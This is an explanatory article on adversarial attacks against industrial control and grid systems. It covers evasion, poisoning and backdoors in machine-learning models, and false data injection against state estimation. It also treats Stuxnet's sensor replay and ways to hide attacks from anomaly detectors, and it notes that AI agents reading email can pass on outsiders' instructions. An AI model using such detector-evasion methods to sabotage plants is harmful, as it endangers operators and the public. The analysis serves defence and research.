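# Adversarial Attacks on Automated Control and Manufacturing, and the Weaponisation of Civilian Technology and Supply Chains

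## The claim, and how automated control works

Automated control means running a physical process, such as treating water, mixing a drug or assembling a car, with sensors, computers and motors instead of constant human attention. Engineers call the computers and networks that do this work operational technology (OT). An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it do harm by corrupting the data, models or instructions it acts on. Intruders have broken into industrial systems for years without using artificial intelligence. Some plants and laboratories now also rely on machine learning, software that draws its rules from data, which has weaknesses of its own. Attackers could also use ordinary connected devices, or the suppliers of parts and software, to reach many places at once.

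Eleonore Pauwels, a specialist in converging technologies at the Global Center on Cooperative Security, described one of the more alarming versions of the danger in *Cyber-biosecurity* (2021), a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE). Biotechnology laboratories and drug factories increasingly automate their work, connect to cloud services and write technicians' know-how into automated protocols, the machine-readable steps that the equipment carries out. Sensors measure the experiment as it runs, and AI software refines the protocol in response. Pauwels argues that adversarial algorithms could exploit weaknesses in these protocols, corrupt the sensor network and so distort the control decisions that depend on it. According to the paper, the results could include drugs that miss their specification, leading to waste and shortages, and spoiled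 stocks of vaccines, antibiotics and cell or immune therapies for cancer.

That argument is almost entirely about what could happen. Pauwels presents it as foresight, urges policymakers and technologists to practise more foresight, and cites no case in which anyone sabotaged production this way. The nearest real event in the paper is a phishing campaign, exposed by IBM in December 2020, in which attackers tried to steal network passwords from executives at organisations that keep COVID-19 vaccines cold. Pauwels suggests that the goal could have been to manipulate information about shipping and storage, but an attempt to steal passwords is weak evidence of that. In an interview for *AI x Biotech*, Pauwels puts the warning more strongly ("This isn't science fiction"). Four years after the Hybrid CoE paper, the World Economic Forum (2025) still based its account of vulnerable AI systems in biology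 on "technical demonstrations".

The claim is plausible in outline, but few cases support it. To judge it, readers need to know something about what a controller does with a sensor reading and where, if anywhere, a learned model is involved.

### One tank, one loop

A single water tank can show the parts of an automated control system. This one is in Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized, six-stage treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. A pump fills the tank, and a sensor measures the water's depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), the PLC turns the pump on when the level falls to a low mark, L, and off when it rises to a high mark, H. Between the two marks, the pump stays on if it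 was on and off if it was off.

That is a complete control loop. L and H are what the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls set points, the targets that the controller works towards. The pump is an actuator, the guide's term for a device that acts on the physical process, as are valves, breakers and motors. The loop is closed because the pump changes the level, which determines what the pump does next. Loops can also nest, with one loop supplying the set point of another. For example, a supervisory computer might raise H every evening to prepare for the morning's demand. Cycle times run from milliseconds to minutes, so nobody can check each decision as it happens.

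Operators monitor the plant on a screen that displays readings and lets them change set points, while a database called a historian stores the record. In SWaT, according to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), the 24 sensors and 27 actuators produce 51 values every second. No operator can follow that many numbers, which is one reason to add an anomaly detector, a program that raises an alarm when plant data depart from what is normal or predicted. For example, if the pump has run for a minute at a known rate, the water should have risen by a known amount. The detector subtracts the predicted level from the measured one to get the residual, and raises an alarm if the residual stays too large for too long. The prediction can come from the equations of the process or from a model trained on past data.

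Equipment may also have a safety interlock, an independent mechanism that stops it before it reaches a dangerous state. For the tank, this could be a separate float switch that cuts power to the pump. The formal version, a safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, logic and final switches or valves. According to NIST, chemical, refinery and nuclear processes typically use such systems. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the ordinary controls. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device. This is convenient, but it presumably gives an intruder in the control network a more direct path to the safety system.

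*Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) explains that if an attacker makes the level reading too low, the pump runs when it should not, which raises the risk of an overflow. The PLC is still following its rule exactly. The control loop contains no machine learning, and the attack does not require any. The operator's screen is little help if it shows the same false reading. A float switch still works because it does not use that reading.

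### Where a learned model may sit

A plant can add machine learning at several points in this loop, and the damage a wrong output can do depends largely on which point.

| Position | What the model does for the tank | What can follow from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | Predicts level and flow, flags departures | An attack raises no alarm, or false alarms wear the staff down |
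| Forecaster | Estimates demand, from which staff or software choose set points | The tank stands too full or too empty at the wrong hour |
| Controller | Chooses the pump's speed | The pump acts on a bad command at once |
| Camera | Recognises leaks, debris or faulty parts | A fault goes unnoticed, or a needless stop follows |
| AI agent | Reads logs and messages, then proposes or makes changes | An outsider's instruction reaches the equipment |

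Government guidance suggests that AI usually has an advisory role in industrial plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partner agencies from six other countries, describes how AI is used at each level of a plant. Predictive models typically run near the process and are used to detect early signs of equipment failure or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models typically run in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Some modern PLCs also run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping the process in a known safe state. CISA wants operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not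 be used to make safety decisions".

It is harder to say how many plants have a learned model at all. Cisco and Sapio Research surveyed more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries, and RCR Wireless (2026) reports that 61 per cent of the industrial organisations run AI in live operations, though only 20 per cent call their deployments mature and fully scaled. An organisation with one AI camera on one production line can count towards the 61 per cent. A survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which is more relevant here, found that 42 per cent of participating manufacturers use machine learning, but only 18 per cent use "physical AI" or closed-loop systems. The term "AI" can also be very broad: CISA's definition could include ladder logic, the decades-old style of PLC programming that expresses the sort of rule the tank follows. Both surveys come from companies that sell AI products or advice,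 so their figures are probably too high. Even if the figures are accurate, many plants have no learned model in the loop, and an attack that exploits what a model has learned cannot affect those plants.

### How to attack a model

If a control system uses a machine-learning model, an attacker can attack the model while it is being built or while it is running. Adversarial machine learning refers to attacks that exploit what a model has learned by altering its inputs, its training data or the model itself. The NIST (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2) sorts these attacks by stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

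Evasion targets a model already in use. The attacker takes a genuine input x, for instance the 51 values that SWaT produces in one second, and adds a small change d, chosen to make the model as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{d}\ \ell\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here f is the model, y is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ measures how far the model's output is from y. The limit ε caps the size of d so that the altered input still looks ordinary. Ways to measure size include counting the values that change and taking the largest change to any single value. The choice matters in a plant, where an attacker may control two sensors completely and the other 49 not at all.

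An attacker who has the model can compute how the loss changes with each component of x. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest techniques in the taxonomy, moves every component by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the result back within the limit after each one. An attacker targeting an anomaly detector wants it to report "normal" while the tank is overflowing.

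Images suit this method well because a pixel can take almost any value. Plant data are more constrained because readings have to be consistent with one another. A flow reading of zero beside an open valve and a running pump looks odd to anyone who knows the process. NIST notes that researchers who applied image-style attacks to network traffic got infeasible inputs and had to build the rules of the domain into the search. Criminals seem to make little use of the mathematics. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

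Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Some poisoning degrades the model overall, which its owner can usually detect from falling accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen cases and is much harder to detect. Industrial anomaly detectors are vulnerable to poisoning because operators often retrain them on recent data as equipment ages. An attacker who can feed false signals into that data can train the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

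A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published example for image classifiers, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels. The finished model worked properly until the patch appeared. An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data needs influence twice, once over that data and again over the live input, to present the trigger. A supplier who tampers with the model itself can skip the training data. (Devices can carry backdoors as well, with no machine learning involved.)

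NIST states that poisoning attacks in general are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process. The documented cases it lists are a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day in 2016, mass attempts to mis-train Gmail's spam filter, and misleading ransomware samples submitted to a shared malware service. All three systems kept learning from material that strangers could send them, which a pump station does not usually do. Pauwels, by contrast, remarks that most AI security studies find adversarial attacks easy to engineer. That is probably true in a laboratory, where the researcher already has the data.

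Results in this field also depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its training data and structure. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a detector's structure but not its parameters.

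NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary customers, and it reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. This is a fair description of attacks on a cloud image service, but it fits a plant badly. An outsider normally cannot query an anomaly detector inside a control network, and each failed query by an insider may set off the alarm that the attack was supposed to avoid. An attacker can instead train a substitute model on similar data and develop the attack against that. The attack often transfers to the real model, but the attacker still needs the similar data.

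### Three different things called an AI attack

News reports and policy papers tend to use one phrase for events that have little in common, and the tank helps to separate them.

An attack on a model exploits what the model has learned. For example, an attacker alters sensor readings so that a trained detector reports a normal water level while the water rises. In an AI-assisted attack, AI helps the attacker plan, write code or adapt, and the target may be a plain PLC with no machine learning. An intrusion without AI involves neither a targeted model nor AI assistance, as when someone logs in with a stolen password and turns on a pump.

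One campaign can combine these; for example, an intruder might use a language model to write the tools and then evade a learned detector once inside. But evidence for one kind of attack is not evidence for the other. A rise in AI-assisted intrusions, which CISA expects as AI systems spread, would not show that anyone can fool a plant's anomaly detector, and a laboratory result on fooling detectors would not show that criminals are about to try it. The defences also differ, since better passwords don't make a model harder to fool.

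The examples in Pauwels span these categories. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used deep learning to place false tumours in hospital CT scans, with a misdiagnosis rate above 90 per cent, which is AI-assisted tampering with data. Researchers at Harvard altered a few pixels in skin images and corrupted an algorithm's diagnosis, which is evasion. Sandia National Laboratories found a vulnerability in genetic-analysis software through which malware could alter raw DNA data. This is a conventional software flaw, even if someone later trains a model on the altered data. The vaccine phishing campaign, as Pauwels describes it, involved no AI. Pauwels writes that hacks "have already resulted in the manipulation" of CT scans and genomes, but the works cited for this are research demonstrations, and none of the paper's examples moved a valve or a pump.

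### Why access usually comes first

To change a sensor reading, an attacker must be somewhere on the path between the sensor and the controller. The SWaT researchers gave themselves that position when they ran 36 attacks on the testbed over four days. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) explains that they hijacked data packets on the plant's communications link and altered sensor values and commands before these reached the PLCs, pumps and valves. In a working plant, gaining access to that link would be a large part of an attacker's work, and often the hardest part.

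Intruders mostly reach industrial control systems by familiar routes. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), by the security-training organisation SANS, surveyed 330 industry professionals. Half of the industrial-control incidents in the survey began with unauthorised external access, according to Dispel's *SANS State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), a vendor page promoting the findings. These incidents may not have had any physical effect, so the figure describes how intruders get in, not what they manage to do afterwards.

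An attacker who can already send commands to the PLC can start the pump directly and has little reason to search for d. Attacking the model is worth the effort when a learned detector would otherwise catch the intrusion, or when the model's output drives the equipment and the attacker can reach the model's inputs but not the controller.

Sometimes those inputs come from outside the plant's network. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard report for policymakers, also covers poisoning, but its introduction opens with attacks of this kind. Its standard example is an attacker who uses a few pieces of tape, with no hacking and no computer, to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light. Anyone who can handle the objects that pass in front of a factory camera can attack it in the same way. An AI agent that reads incoming email takes input from anyone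 who writes to it, and a model from an outside supplier may already be corrupted when it arrives.

Some OT devices now come with built-in AI that needs an internet connection, which can open a new network path. CISA therefore advises plants to push data out to the model and to give the model no standing connection back in. A corrupted forecast can then still mislead the engineer who reads it, but it cannot start a pump.

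## False sensor readings that a controller accepts

The PLC in the tank example has one level sensor and nothing to compare it with. A power grid's control centre can check meters against each other, because the power flowing down one line limits what can flow down its neighbours. A single false reading usually conflicts with the others, so the control centre can discard it. Engineers designed this check for faulty meters. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows how the grid is wired can get past it with several false readings that agree with one another. Neither the check nor the attack involves machine learning.

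### How a grid checks its meters

A control centre collects readings of the power entering the grid at each bus (a point where lines meet) and flowing along each line. It uses these readings to estimate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angle at each bus, because differences in angle drive the flow of power. Operators rely on this calculation, called state estimation, to decide, for example, whether to raise the output of one generator in case another fails.

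In the simplest version, which engineers call the DC model, the readings depend linearly on the state:

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H depends on the wiring and the electrical properties of the lines, and it converts any state into the readings that state would produce. Grids normally have more meters than unknowns, so the control centre looks for the state that fits all the readings best. The least-squares estimate is

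$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is then z − Hx̂, and if its size is above a threshold τ, at least one reading is probably bad.

Suppose three parallel lines connect two buses, and the only unknown is the difference in voltage angle between the two buses. Two lines are identical, and the third carries twice as much power for the same angle, so H = (1, 1, 2). The meters are equally accurate and, to keep the arithmetic simple, free of noise.

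| Readings | Estimate | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|
| True readings (10, 10, 20) | 10 | 0 |
| 1 added to the first meter only (11, 10, 20) | 10.17 | 0.91 |
| (1, 1, 2) added across all three (11, 11, 22) | 11 | 0 |

The change to one meter barely moves the estimate, and a test with a threshold of 0.5 would detect it. The change to all three moves the estimate by one unit and leaves no residual. Lowering the threshold would not expose this second change, because accurate meters would also read (11, 11, 22) if the true state were 11.

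The same thing works for a grid of any size. The attacker picks the error c that they want in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. Because the estimate is linear in z, it shifts by exactly c, and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is the old one. If the true readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too. Power engineers already had methods for finding several related bad readings at once, but those methods also started from the residual and so had the same weakness.

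*From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains this physically. The differences in voltage angle around any closed loop of lines must add up to zero, and the residual test in effect checks whether the reported flows satisfy this rule. In the example, the first two lines form a loop, so their readings must match. The third line forms a loop with the first, so its reading must be twice as large. False readings pass the test if they satisfy the rule around every loop. The rule does not constrain a line that belongs to no loop, such as the only connection to a remote town, so an attacker can change that line's reading freely if the only meters are flow meters.

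### What the attacker needs

The journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), tested the attack in simulation on standard model grids, the largest of which has 300 buses and 1,122 meters. An attacker who could choose which meters to corrupt needed only four to put some error into the estimate, because each bus affects only the readings near it and the least connected bus affects four. Putting a specific error into any one chosen variable took at most 27 meters. Putting errors into ten variables while leaving the others unchanged took between 55 and 140 meters.

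Attackers who cannot choose which meters they control do much worse. With 30 per cent of the meters picked at random, a workable attack existed about 60 per cent of the time on the 300-bus grid and about 10 per cent of the time on a 118-bus grid. Success is certain only if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, or more than 822 of the 1,122 on the 300-bus grid.

The figure of four meters is less alarming than it looks, because changing them produces an error at one poorly connected point that may not matter to anybody. But counting meters can also make the attack seem harder than it is. Although many meters sit inside protected substations, an attacker who breaks into a computer that collects their readings could change many of those readings at once.

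The attacker also needs to know the matrix H. According to Liu and colleagues, H changes often because equipment fails and utilities take it out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. They add that experienced operators may notice a problem even when the software does not.

If nobody notices the false readings, operators may act on a false picture of the grid. The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) lists unstable states and voltage collapse as possible results. It also notes that an attack can do harm even when the control centre detects it, because discarding the bad readings may leave part of the grid unobservable. However, the simulations by Liu and colleagues measure errors in an estimate. Whether such an error leads to a blackout depends on how operators and protective equipment respond,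 which the simulations leave out.

They also use the DC model, while real grids carry alternating current and follow nonlinear equations. Liu and colleagues accept that their attack may have limited effect on large grids for this reason. But using the full equations does not remove the weakness. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the residual in an AC grid measures how far the readings are from the nearest physically possible set of readings. False readings that are physically possible, or very close to it, therefore pass, however the attacker found them.

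### Replayed readings and Stuxnet

An attacker who cannot calculate consistent false readings can record real ones and replay them later. The recorded readings agree with one another because they are real measurements, and they still look plausible if the process is steady. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to intruders who record security video and play it back during the break-in.

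The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and that security companies identified in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the malware's code and from photographs and film of the plant. An early version, uploaded to a public malware-scanning site in 2007, attacked the protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and released excess gas pressure.

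The malware ran on the controllers that operated the plant's protection system, between the sensors and the legitimate control program. When the attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and played them back in a loop. The control program kept running but received only the recording, as did the operators' screens and any software alarms. Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, which put extra stress on the rotors. Separate pressure controllers should have opened exhaust valves. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware had changed their sensor calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal.

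A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the rotors, from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for about fifteen minutes and, in another run, down to 120 and back up. According to Langner, this version suspended the legitimate program, so the controller's memory kept the last normal speeds, and any screen connected to it would have shown those. Many accounts wrongly attribute the recording to this version, which replayed nothing. The unchanging reading was convincing enough because rotor speed is normally constant. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the difference if they had taken off their ear protection.

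The tank in SWaT fills and drains all day, so its readings repeat even without a replay attack. Industrial processes often repeat themselves in normal operation, which is why Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, warn against treating repetition alone as an alarm. They found that frozen readings, like the ones on the Natanz rotor controllers, were typical of the attacks recorded at SWaT.

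An attacker who replays data does not need the mathematics, but Stuxnet's makers still had to know the plant in great detail. The early version worked only with a particular arrangement of centrifuges, and Iran's later changes to that arrangement would have made this version useless. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, including a working mock-up of the centrifuges with real uranium hexafluoride. An attacker who did not mind being discovered could skip most of that work. It is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did, and Langner notes that there is no information on how many controllers were infected.

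### Catching a recording

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed catching replayed sensor readings with a method engineers call physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the detector checks that the process responds to it.

Suppose the tank had a variable-speed pump, and the controller randomly raised or lowered its speed by 1 or 2 per cent every minute. The water would then rise slightly faster or slower each minute, and the detector could use the speed changes to predict by how much. A recording from yesterday would contain the response to yesterday's changes, so it would not fit the prediction, and the residual would grow.

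A stronger signal is easier to find in the readings but disturbs the process more, so *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) treats the design as a trade-off between detecting attacks and controlling the process well. Some equipment also limits the signals that can be used. SWaT's real pumps, for example, are either on or off, and switching them rapidly would damage them.

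*Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, makes the more general case for such tests by showing that a detector that only monitors the process can fail against an attacker who has a model of the process and access to some of its inputs and outputs. A watermark gives that attacker something new to reproduce, but it has to stay secret, because an attacker who can read the altered commands and predict the process's response could add that response to the false readings. A watermark would probably have exposed Stuxnet's 21-second loop if the check had run on a separate, clean computer. The malware could have interfered with a check that ran on the infected controllers.

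### How much damage can stay hidden

An attacker can still falsify a reading slightly even when this changes the residual and the operator checks it properly, because meters are never perfect and every detector tolerates small errors. With a threshold of 0.5 in the three-line example, someone who controls only the first meter can add about 0.55 to its reading without triggering an alarm, which moves the estimate by 0.09.

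In a control loop, small errors like this can add up because each false reading affects the next command. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) extended the analysis from grid estimates to feedback control, where an attacker who controls some of the sensors tries to destabilise a process without setting off its failure detector.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes that such an attacker knows the detector's model, test and threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so it can't be used to compare detectors. The researchers instead measured how far the attacker can push the process per unit of time and how often the detector raises false alarms. A lower threshold limits the attacker more but causes more false alarms.

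The type of test matters a lot here. Most of the earlier work they surveyed used a stateless test, which compares each residual with the threshold and then forgets it. An attacker can be wrong by almost τ at every step, indefinitely. A stateful test keeps a running total:

$$S_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta\big)$$

Here r is the residual at step k, δ is an allowance for ordinary noise, and the alarm sounds when S passes τ. An attacker can use up that margin only once. After that, each false reading can differ from the prediction by only δ.

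The researchers tried both tests on a tank at SWaT. The PLC closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres. To cause an overflow, the attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one, so that the real level is 0.3 metres higher when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The stateful test prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

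Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable. It is eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank, and a plant with a hundred detectors set this way would have a false alarm roughly every two minutes. Staff would probably raise the thresholds, which would let an attacker falsify readings by a larger amount without triggering an alarm.

The results were worse for the part of SWaT that controls acidity by adding hydrochloric acid. Below a pH of 5, the water damages filter membranes and pipes. In the first experiments, a simple linear model with a stateful test caught every attack the researchers tried. But when they tested a more detailed linear model against an attacker who stayed below the detection threshold, the pH could fall below 5 in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model increased this to more than five minutes. Given enough time, the attacker could cause the damage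 under any of the models, so the detector only delayed it.

Better models leave an attacker less room to act undetected. In a study using traffic from a large American water facility with more than 100 PLCs, a detector that used the correlation between two signals limited an attacker who had corrupted only one of them. The study also found that an attack on a pump or valve is harder to hide than an attack on a sensor, because the attacker cannot predict exactly how the process will respond. In simulations of grid frequency, a common type of controller that corrects for accumulated error eventually cancelled an attack on the actuators, but not an attack on the sensors.

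An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator faces none of these limits and can report exactly the readings that the detector predicts while driving the equipment into any state. Stuxnet's pressure attack came close to this. A mechanical relief valve or the tank's float switch could still stop the process.

### What AI could add

The calculations behind these attacks take little computing power. Liu and colleagues found their four-meter attack on the 300-bus grid in about a tenth of a second on an ordinary PC. Learning how the system behaves and getting access to its meters are harder, and AI mainly helps with the first.

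Most early research assumed that the attacker knew the grid completely, according to the survey *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016). Later work weakened that assumption, at first without neural networks. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (Higgins, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who can observe power flows can work out the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. Li and colleagues calculated the minimum an attacker must learn to be able to carry out every hidden attack possible in the DC model. This minimum consists of the loops in the grid and the relative properties of the lines within them, and they give a method for reconstructing it from past readings alone. They consider it almost impossible to identify the loops in an AC grid from readings alone, though an attacker who also has a map of the lines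 can do much better.

For the AC case, Xiao and Weng used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses readings and then reconstructs them. They proved that an ordinary autoencoder can reproduce every genuine reading perfectly and still produce physically impossible ones when someone alters the compressed version. They therefore built the general form of the AC power equations into the network and trained it on past readings, without giving it the details of the particular grid. In simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses, they used it to show how false readings can get past residual tests. This does not really contradict Li and colleagues, who include both Xiao and Weng, because an attacker needs only one false picture that works, not every possible one.

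However, an attacker must first obtain the past readings. Xiao and Weng simulated theirs using real patterns of electricity consumption, and suggest that attackers could get such data from the outside analytics companies that increasingly process it for utilities. That is possible, but it requires another break-in or a leak.

Takiddin (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, assumes a still more limited attacker, who has no internal information about the grid or its detector and can change only some of the sensors. A generative model therefore has to produce false readings consistent with those the attacker cannot change. Takiddin argues that earlier studies can overstate what attackers can do because they ignore this restriction, and that a high rate of evasion matters little if the false readings hardly change the estimate.

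Learned models could therefore make false data injection easier by replacing engineering information that an attacker would otherwise have to steal. They could also make it more adaptive if the attacker retrains the models as the grid changes. The attacker would still need write access to the grid's meters.

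## Evading and poisoning machine-learning alarms in plants

The residual test for a power grid uses equations that engineers already have. Writing equally good equations for a plant with dozens of pumps, valves and chemical doses takes a lot of work, so many researchers instead train a model on records of normal operation to learn how the readings relate. An attacker's false readings must still fit these learned relations, but the relations can be much less complete than the physics of the plant.

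### How a learned detector decides

Some learned detectors predict the next readings from the last few. Others use an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the current readings. An autoencoder trained only on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. Neither design needs examples of attacks, which is a big advantage because plant owners can hardly damage their equipment to collect them.

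With n readings, the usual measure of error is the average squared difference between each reading s and the model's output o:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

A reconstruction-based detector raises an alarm when its error ε exceeds a threshold θ. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a detector whose designers had set θ so that the errors for 99.5 per cent of the normal training records fell below it. The detector also averaged the error over several time steps so that one odd reading would not trigger an alarm.

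An average over many sensors can hide a large error in one of them. Suppose a plant has 43 readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the alarm threshold θ is 0.001. If the other 42 readings match the model's output exactly, the last one can be wrong by the square root of 43 × 0.001, or about a fifth of its full range, before the alarm sounds. The real margin is usually smaller, because a wrong tank level also distorts the network's reconstruction of related readings, such as the flow through the pump.

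### What holds the attacker back

Plant readings have to be consistent with one another, so an attacker who hides a rising tank level must change the flow readings too. In a water network, the flow meters may be connected to different PLCs several kilometres apart, and an attacker who has broken into one pumping station usually controls only the sensors there.

Some values also come in fixed steps. A pump is either on or off, so a calculated status of 0.4 would look wrong, and a stopped pump's speed must be zero. The attacker must calculate values that meet these constraints before the next reading is due, which can be a second away. Because a failed query could raise the alarm, the black-box attacker in Erba and colleagues' work never queries the detector.

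### Hiding attacks on two water systems

Erba and colleagues tested their methods on two datasets. BATADAL simulates a water distribution network, with 43 readings, a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a physical testbed in Singapore, and they used data from 82 sensors covering 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. Both datasets already included the attacks on the process. The researchers altered only the readings that the PLCs send to the supervisory computer, where the detector runs.

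The study compared three ways of hiding an attack. The simplest was to replay readings from the same hour on an earlier day. The white-box attacker repeatedly found the reading with the largest error and changed it, within its normal range, until the total error fell below the alarm threshold. The black-box attacker trained a separate autoencoder on normal traffic from the plant and passed the abnormal readings through it, which brought them closer to normal.

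The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack time steps it flags. In the rows for one PLC, the attacker could read everything but change only the sensors connected to that PLC.

| Data, and sensors the attacker can change | Nothing hidden | Replay | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, one PLC | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
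| WADI, all | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| WADI, one PLC | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

An attacker who controls every sensor hardly needs machine learning, since replaying recorded readings works at least as well and requires no calculation. The learned methods are useful when the attacker controls only some sensors, because replayed readings then clash with the genuine ones. The researchers conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95 per cent of the readings. That is too sweeping, because replaying the readings from one PLC's sensors on BATADAL cut the detector's recall almost as much as the other methods did. On WADI it made almost no difference, so the result seems to depend heavily on which sensors the attacker controls.

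The black-box method is more worrying because it requires little. With about 16 hours of recorded WADI traffic, it reduced the detector's recall to 0.24, and it took about five milliseconds to generate each set of false readings. Using the full two weeks of traffic produced a weaker attack, with recall at 0.31, so differences of this size may be noise. When the attacker could read and change data from only one PLC, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. The same false readings also reduced the recall of two other kinds of neural detector, which the attacker had never seen.

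The researchers then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed and repeated five of the physical attacks. It caught four when the attacks were not concealed and none when either method was used to alter the sensor readings. The test assumed that the attacker controlled every sensor, which makes evasion easier, and the researchers simulated the tampering instead of breaking into the network.

### Flat lines and random noise

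In a 2020 preprint, *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Nils Ole Tippenhauer followed this up with much cruder attacks on four detectors that learn from data without deep neural networks. The attacker either replayed old readings, reported each sensor's long-term average as a constant, or drew random values with the right average and spread. Three of the four detectors mostly missed flat or randomly jumping tank levels that a person looking at the screen would notice.

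One of the three detectors was a version of the stateful test that did well in Urbina and colleagues' experiment on the SWaT tank. In the preprint, it monitored a pressure sensor in BATADAL, predicting each reading from the previous 20. Its recall started at only 0.28 and fell to zero when the attacker reported a constant value. In the tank experiment, the attacker had to cause the overflow through the false reading, so the test limited how fast the damage could happen. In the preprint, the attacker damages the process by some other route, so the false reading only has to look predictable, and a constant is easy to predict.

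Another detector searched the plant data for invariants, rules that always hold in normal operation, such as "when this pump is on, that flow is above zero". Freezing every reading at a constant value reduced its recall from 0.47 to 0.0005, because the plant appeared to be standing still and hardly any of the rules applied. Changing only 4 of the 43 readings reduced recall to 0.014. But these figures may understate the original detector's performance, because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild it from the published description, without all of its settings, and could not reproduce its reported results on SWaT or WADI.

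The fourth detector resisted both constants and random noise, with recall staying at 1.00. It compared each set of readings from three sensors with the set 100 time steps later. Replaying all three sensors defeated it completely, but replaying two left recall at 0.77. When the researchers retrained it without the later readings, reporting the usual median values reduced recall to zero. When they limited it to one sensor at a time, all of their attacks worked. Its resistance therefore came from comparing readings across sensors and over time simultaneously. A version trained only on normal data was just as robust. However, the test used a simulator with three sensors, and a real plant has many more relations to learn.

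### Baiting AI and the timing of messages

An attacker can also delay messages without changing the values they carry. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Baiting AI* on a testbed where two reservoirs feed a mixing tank, using equipment that factories buy, including a Siemens PLC and Cisco network hardware. If the message that the tank has reached its target level arrives late, the valve stays open slightly too long and the mixture is slightly wrong. Badly timed commands can also make valves and pumps work more often than necessary, which wears them out sooner.

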